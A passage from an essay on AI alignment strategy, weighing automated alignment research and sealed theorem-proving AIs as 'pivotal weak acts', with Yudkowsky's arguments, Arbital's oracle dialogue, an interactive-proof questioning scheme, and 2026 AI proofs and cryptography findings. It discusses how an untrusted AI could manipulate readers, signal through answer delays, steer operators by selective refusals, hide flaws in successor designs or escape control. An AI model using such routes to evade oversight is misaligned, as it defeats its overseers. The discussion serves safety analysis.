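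That is a good reason to automate alignment research, but it does not make the outcome safe. Suppose people working without agents would develop a dangerous AI in ten years and work out how to align it in the same ten years. If agents do capabilities research ten times as fast as people but alignment research only four times as fast, the dangerous AI arrives after one year and the means of aligning it after two and a half.

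Alignment research may well be slower than capabilities research, because developers can measure a model's abilities directly but have to infer its intentions from indirect signs. Chen and colleagues expect the same problem. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip, but some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and studying these takes many long runs. More agents would not shorten those runs, just as faster thinking would not have sped up the uploads' experiments.

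OpenAI's figures give a little reason for hope about how companies divide their effort. The time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new staff, people moving from other work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The increase came largely from staffing decisions, which a company could reverse.

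Some of the people leading this work worry about its speed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September of new dangers from the acceleration. He called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily. Leike also warns that little time may be left to work out how to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith concludes that restraint in building more capable AIs remains extremely important even if automated research goes well. An alignment researcher, human or AI, cannot stop another company from building more capable AIs, so this route needs something like Plan A to give it time.

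### Whether useful work requires a dangerous mind

Yudkowsky doubts that people could safely give the job to any AI. Alignment research requires writing AI code and modelling human psychology, the two abilities he considered more dangerous than designing nanomachines. An AI that understands how another AI might deceive its makers, and why they would fail to notice, knows most of what it would need to deceive them itself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares used a similar argument against OpenAI's plan. A weak AI might help people understand other AIs a little better, but they thought one clever enough to solve the whole problem would be too dangerous to rely on.

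Yudkowsky has also argued that developers cannot train an AI to have good ideas about alignment the way they train one to play chess. A chess game has a clear result to train on, but people who have not solved alignment cannot reliably tell a correct proposal from a persuasive one, as the disagreements among today's researchers show. An AI trained on their approval would therefore learn to persuade them.

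If Yudkowsky's claim is that AIs can do no useful alignment work until they are dangerous, the experiments have refuted it. Claude Opus 4.6 could not have taken over the world, and it found better methods than two specialists had on a problem that OpenAI's team considered important. But he is mainly concerned with work that would decide the outcome, and neither experiment came close to that, because the agents reduced known faults in models that people can still supervise.

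Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best experts, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. On this view, AI will be able to do the research by the time it can escape, if not sooner. Yudkowsky thinks the ability to escape will come first or at the same time. Both could be right if the two abilities arrive at about the same time.

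Events in 2026 fit that possibility fairly well. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network still could not do the work of a leading alignment researcher, but already nobody could call them safe merely because their abilities were limited. Developers who want better alignment research from AIs will probably have to use systems that could do serious harm, and guard against that harm while the systems work.

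## An AI that only proves theorems

An AI that only proved mathematical theorems might be very useful without being dangerous. A computer can check its proofs, so no one has to read them or trust their author. Yudkowsky believes that no AI can be both too weak to do great harm and strong enough to protect the world from other AIs. But he once said that if a proof could save the world, he would put research on theorem provers ahead of everything else. In 2026, AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so his expectations can now be compared with what happened.

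### The argument that no pivotal weak act exists

Yudkowsky's argument against pivotal weak acts, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, has three steps:

1. Preventing every other developer from building a dangerous AGI takes a great deal of power over the world.
2. An AI with that much power is not passively safe, because it is no longer weak.
3. If something easier would work, people could do it today without AI.

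Yudkowsky supports the need for great power mainly with the example of having GPT-4 post well-informed scientific arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He says this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. If somebody did stop Facebook, an open-source group might do the same within another year. The example shows that one mild act would fail. His case against other weak acts is that people have searched for a pivotal one without finding it, and he says there is no reason why one should exist.

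Yudkowsky's reason for the third step is that people can't solve the problem now because their opponents are about as capable as they are, so they would need an AI that can work out things they can't. This is convincing where people lack the ability to act, but less so where they lack the will. Governments could already inspect data centres and track chips if they agreed to. A weak AI might make them more willing to agree, a possibility Yudkowsky dismisses without much argument.

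The second step has the least support. Yudkowsky's best argument for it is that a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. But this treats power as a single quantity, and a chess program can beat every human player without threatening anyone. A commenter on LessWrong offered a better argument, that an AI able to defeat other developers' plans could also defeat its own makers' plans, since they are AI developers too and protect their computers in much the same way. This is a good argument against using an AI for sabotage, but proving a theorem doesn't require defeating anyone's plans.

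*AGI Ruin* also rules out two kinds of pivotal weak act. In one, developers train an AI in a safe setting where millions of failures do little harm, then use the resulting skill to save the world. In the other, the AI produces something that people can fully check before they use it. Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

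### Why a theorem prover looked like the best exception

Mathematics comes close to meeting both descriptions. In a formal language such as Lean, each line of a proof has to follow from earlier lines by fixed rules, and a fairly small program can check whether it does. A mathematician needs to understand only the statement of the theorem, even if the proof is too long or strange for any human to follow. An AI can also practise on millions of theorems, and a failed proof harms nobody.

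*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* collects what Yudkowsky said about theorem-proving AIs in his debate with Ngo. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. People might then survive by building a "shallow mind" that had learned a huge number of simple proof patterns by practising against itself. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, but would compensate with memory and a very long search. Yudkowsky was not sure this would work, but his theory of intelligence did not rule it out.

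He worried that an AI that learned to do mathematics the way humans do might also learn to manipulate people, because human mathematicians use the same general abilities that their ancestors used to chip stone axes and deal with one another. He also did not know how to build even a pure theorem prover without killing everybody, though he thought it would probably be much easier to make safe than an AI that acts in the world.

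*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes a wider use of proofs, in which an AI would have to prove that an action is safe before taking it. The proof could be checked whether or not the AI was aligned. This suits software, where engineers can say exactly what a program must never do. But the proposal also relies on precise models of physical and social systems, and nobody has a formal model of a society that could be used to prove that an action will do no harm. Also, a company that used this method on all its own AIs would not stop a rival from running AIs without it.

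### Arbital's sealed prover

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an unfinished dialogue about how restricted an untrusted AI must be for people to use it safely. Alice suggests sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon, where it only answers questions and sends its answers by radio. Bob replies that it could manipulate whoever reads them. Alice then limits its output to a few bits and fixes when each answer arrives, so that the AI can't send information through the delay. Bob objects that an AI asked to choose between two policies could still pick the one more likely to lead to a hostile AI.

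Alice's last version can only try to prove theorems people chose in advance, using the standard axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory. A checking program reports 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but says the AI is now useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world.

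Alice says the machine might advance mathematics by two hundred years. Bob answers that it would put some fields decades ahead but MIRI's research perhaps a week or a month ahead, because MIRI rarely knew exactly which theorem it wanted to prove. Most of MIRI's work was thinking of the theorems. If the AI were allowed to suggest them, it could hide a flaw in the design of a later AI.

Arbital therefore does not count a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as pivotal. The page says that if a reader thought of "some spectacularly clever use" for the prover, MIRI would make it a priority.

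### The missing theorem

The obvious use would be to prove that an AI design is aligned. A reader once asked Yudkowsky whether a prover could find an optimisation method that never creates another optimiser with different goals. Yudkowsky thought the main difficulty was stating the theorem. His example was a theorem that an AGI would put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. Anyone who could state that, he said, would already have done more than all the work of aligning the AGI.

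Another participant explained why. Suppose f is a program that takes a description of how each action leads to an outcome and returns an action. It may be possible to prove that if the description is correct, f always picks an action with a high score. But somebody still has to describe the world accurately, work out what each action would cause, and decide how good each result would be. A person who could write all of that in mathematics would have solved alignment and could describe an aligned AI directly.

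This objection applies to a complete proof of alignment. Smaller theorems about one part of a system might still be useful, and the participant acknowledged that some much simpler statement might be enough for a pivotal act. But nobody had proposed such a statement, and hardly anyone seemed to be looking for one.

### A plan to make money and watch other developers

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes getting round the missing theorem by selling what a prover can do. The owners would first use the prover to make $100 billion or more, perhaps in finance, nuclear energy or materials science. They would then set up a private or multinational intelligence agency to look for dangerous AGI projects, and the prover would help by finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography and in software. Finally, the agency would persuade developers to stop and support an international ban, ideally becoming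 the internationally recognised body responsible for it.

The plan's author called an earlier version "stupid" in the hope that readers would improve it. According to the post, the US National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, spends $10 billion a year and the CIA $15 billion. So $100 billion would pay for the equivalent of both agencies for four years, but would cover only about five weeks of the world's spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

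A commenter pointed out that these were really two plans, one to get rich and one to save the world with the money. Many clever people were already trying to make money with AI, the commenter said, and it would be easier to persuade a billionaire or a government to pay. The author agreed, and added that this could start without waiting for the AI. That means the prover is not essential, so the plan no longer qualifies as a pivotal weak act. Another commenter warned that others would try to steal such a profitable AI. The author proposed keeping it offline in a shielded room, but that might not keep out a government.

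Codebreaking could give the agency information that no billionaire can buy. But knowing about a secret project does not stop it. The author also admitted having thought much less about the ban than about the other steps. Governments would have good reason to shut down a private organisation that was reading their messages.

### Questioning an AI that nobody trusts

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, posted in 2022 as a reply to *AGI Ruin*, looks for a way to get more than one bit out of a sealed AI. It starts with problems in the class NP, for which anyone who has a solution can quickly prove that the answer is "yes". For example, finding a lock's password may be very hard, but trying one is easy. A "no" is harder to prove, because it means that no possible password works.

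Interactive proofs can show that the answer to a question is "no". For example, a friend can convince a colour-blind person that two balls are not the same colour. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the friend whether they moved. If the balls look the same, the friend, who can't see the coin, can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every problem in the much larger class PSPACE, which contains all the problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

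The operators could use this to obtain a whole design. They write a mathematical test that a good design must pass and ask whether any passing design, written in ones and zeros, begins with 0. They write down 0 if the AI proves that one does, or 1 if it proves that none does, and then ask about the next digit. A design a million digits long takes about a million questions. The result is the passing design that comes first in numerical order, so the AI cannot choose among them.

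According to the post, a theorem-proving AI could clearly find proofs, write software to a specification and break cryptography, but these uses would probably not be pivotal. They would bring money and power, and might also attract more investment into AI. The AI could probably design better AIs too, but that would not be pivotal. Designing nanotechnology would be pivotal, though it is unclear whether anyone could write the test. Designing an AI whose workings people can understand might also be pivotal, if researchers could define mathematically what makes a design understandable.

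The post calls the AI's ability to refuse to answer a potentially fatal problem. If the AI could prove all of 100 statements, it could choose any of 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of answers and silences, and so steer its operators towards questions of its choosing. The operators could fix the questions in advance, but they might not know enough to choose useful ones. They could also switch to another AI when one seemed uncooperative, though it is hard to tell a refusal from a failure. The AI could also send a message by delaying its answers, so the operators would have to release every answer at a set time. The proofs might also take so much extra computing that a careful team fell behind.

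Even if the AI always answered, its operators would still have to write the test. If they asked for machines that destroy AI chips and forgot to require that the machines be harmless in human lungs, the first design in numerical order could easily kill people. This could happen without the AI planning it, because a design that meets an incomplete specification can do anything the specification doesn't rule out. The method removes the AI's freedom to deceive the operators in its answers, but they still have to know exactly what they want.

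### The proofs of October and November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Alpöge did not publish a version for human readers, and said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

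On the day of the release, Yates (2026) explained in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still had to make sure the theorem in the computer was really the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) settled this a day later. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been mathematically proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

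This is close to what Alice wanted. The checkers ran on a plain copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes. Sutherland used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run the checks. Yudkowsky has warned that an AI asked to check another AI's work might collude with it. But here ordinary programs decided whether the proof was valid, and dozens of other people had compiled it themselves.

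A month earlier, on 26 October, OpenAI had released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The result is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a $1 million prize. The other half, which concerns the lowest energy the theory's particles can have, was still open in late November.

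These results confirm that machine checking can make an AI's work trustworthy even when nobody has read it. They also support Arbital's conclusion, since the famous theorems of 2026 did not solve alignment or stop any developer. Bob's low estimate of what a prover would do for MIRI's kind of research looks about right so far. But researchers have had such provers for only a few months, and may still find theorems about AI worth proving.

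Yudkowsky nevertheless took the Riemann proof as a serious warning. Williams quotes him as calling it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing it to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Uranium at that level is unsuitable for a bomb, but most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is done. Williams adds that this view could be wrong, because the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding.

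The proof is stronger evidence that people predict AI badly. Forecasters with good records had given a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A developer who relies on an AI being too weak for some dangerous task is making a similar forecast. People may have been able to prove the hypothesis without AI, though. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a 900-page proof without it, which other mathematicians were still checking in late November.

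Williams notes that the skills used to prove theorems resemble those needed to make AI models more capable, though nobody knows whether a good theorem prover would speed up AI progress. If it did, it would leave less time for alignment work, unless its owners kept it away from AI research.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. The companies also said the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, which some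 post-quantum systems use.

The companies had told the American government first, and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, they will not publish their methods. Both had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent.

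*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* named an attack on widely used cryptography as the first use for its intelligence agency. That plan looks worse now that two companies have separately found weaknesses in such cryptography. An agency could not expect to be the only one to find them for long, and the companies warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". The advantage also disappears as organisations change their systems. The interactive-proof proposal described this ability as impressive but not pivotal, which seems correct.

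An AI that breaks cryptography could help a criminal or a hostile state, or help a misaligned AI escape its owners' control. The discovery gives governments and companies a reason to replace vulnerable systems quickly. Replacing them should make a later AI's attacks harder, but it does not limit anyone's AI training or make any AI better aligned.

### General models instead of specialists

Yudkowsky's hope depended on a prover that was good at little else. Google DeepMind came fairly close to building one in 2024 with AlphaProof, which combined a language model with the search method of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaProof was trained on millions of formal problems. Together with a companion program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

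Claude is a general model, and people use models of the same family to write software, run alignment experiments and hold conversations. The two companies have not described the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses, but they said they run such tests to learn what a model can do before they release it, which suggests that these models are also general products. The narrow parts of the Riemann project were the proof checkers, which were safe because they did very little.

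An AI specialized in proving theorems might still have been able to do the same work, but companies have little reason to build one when a general model can prove theorems and also do many other jobs that customers pay for. A general model can also draw on what it has learned about programming and written mathematics. A team that gave this up would probably need more time to prove the same theorems, and would have to find funding while its competitors sold general models.

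Operators could instead seal a general model in Arbital's box and accept only proofs of statements they had written. Its wider abilities would do less harm there, as long as it couldn't get out and nobody read the proofs. But Alpöge worked in almost the opposite way. By his account, he brought an idea from a simpler problem and found the right setting for it, and Claude then suggested much of what followed and got well ahead of him. They worked out what to prove along the way by exchanging ideas for weeks, which is the kind of open conversation with an untrusted AI that Bob had warned against.
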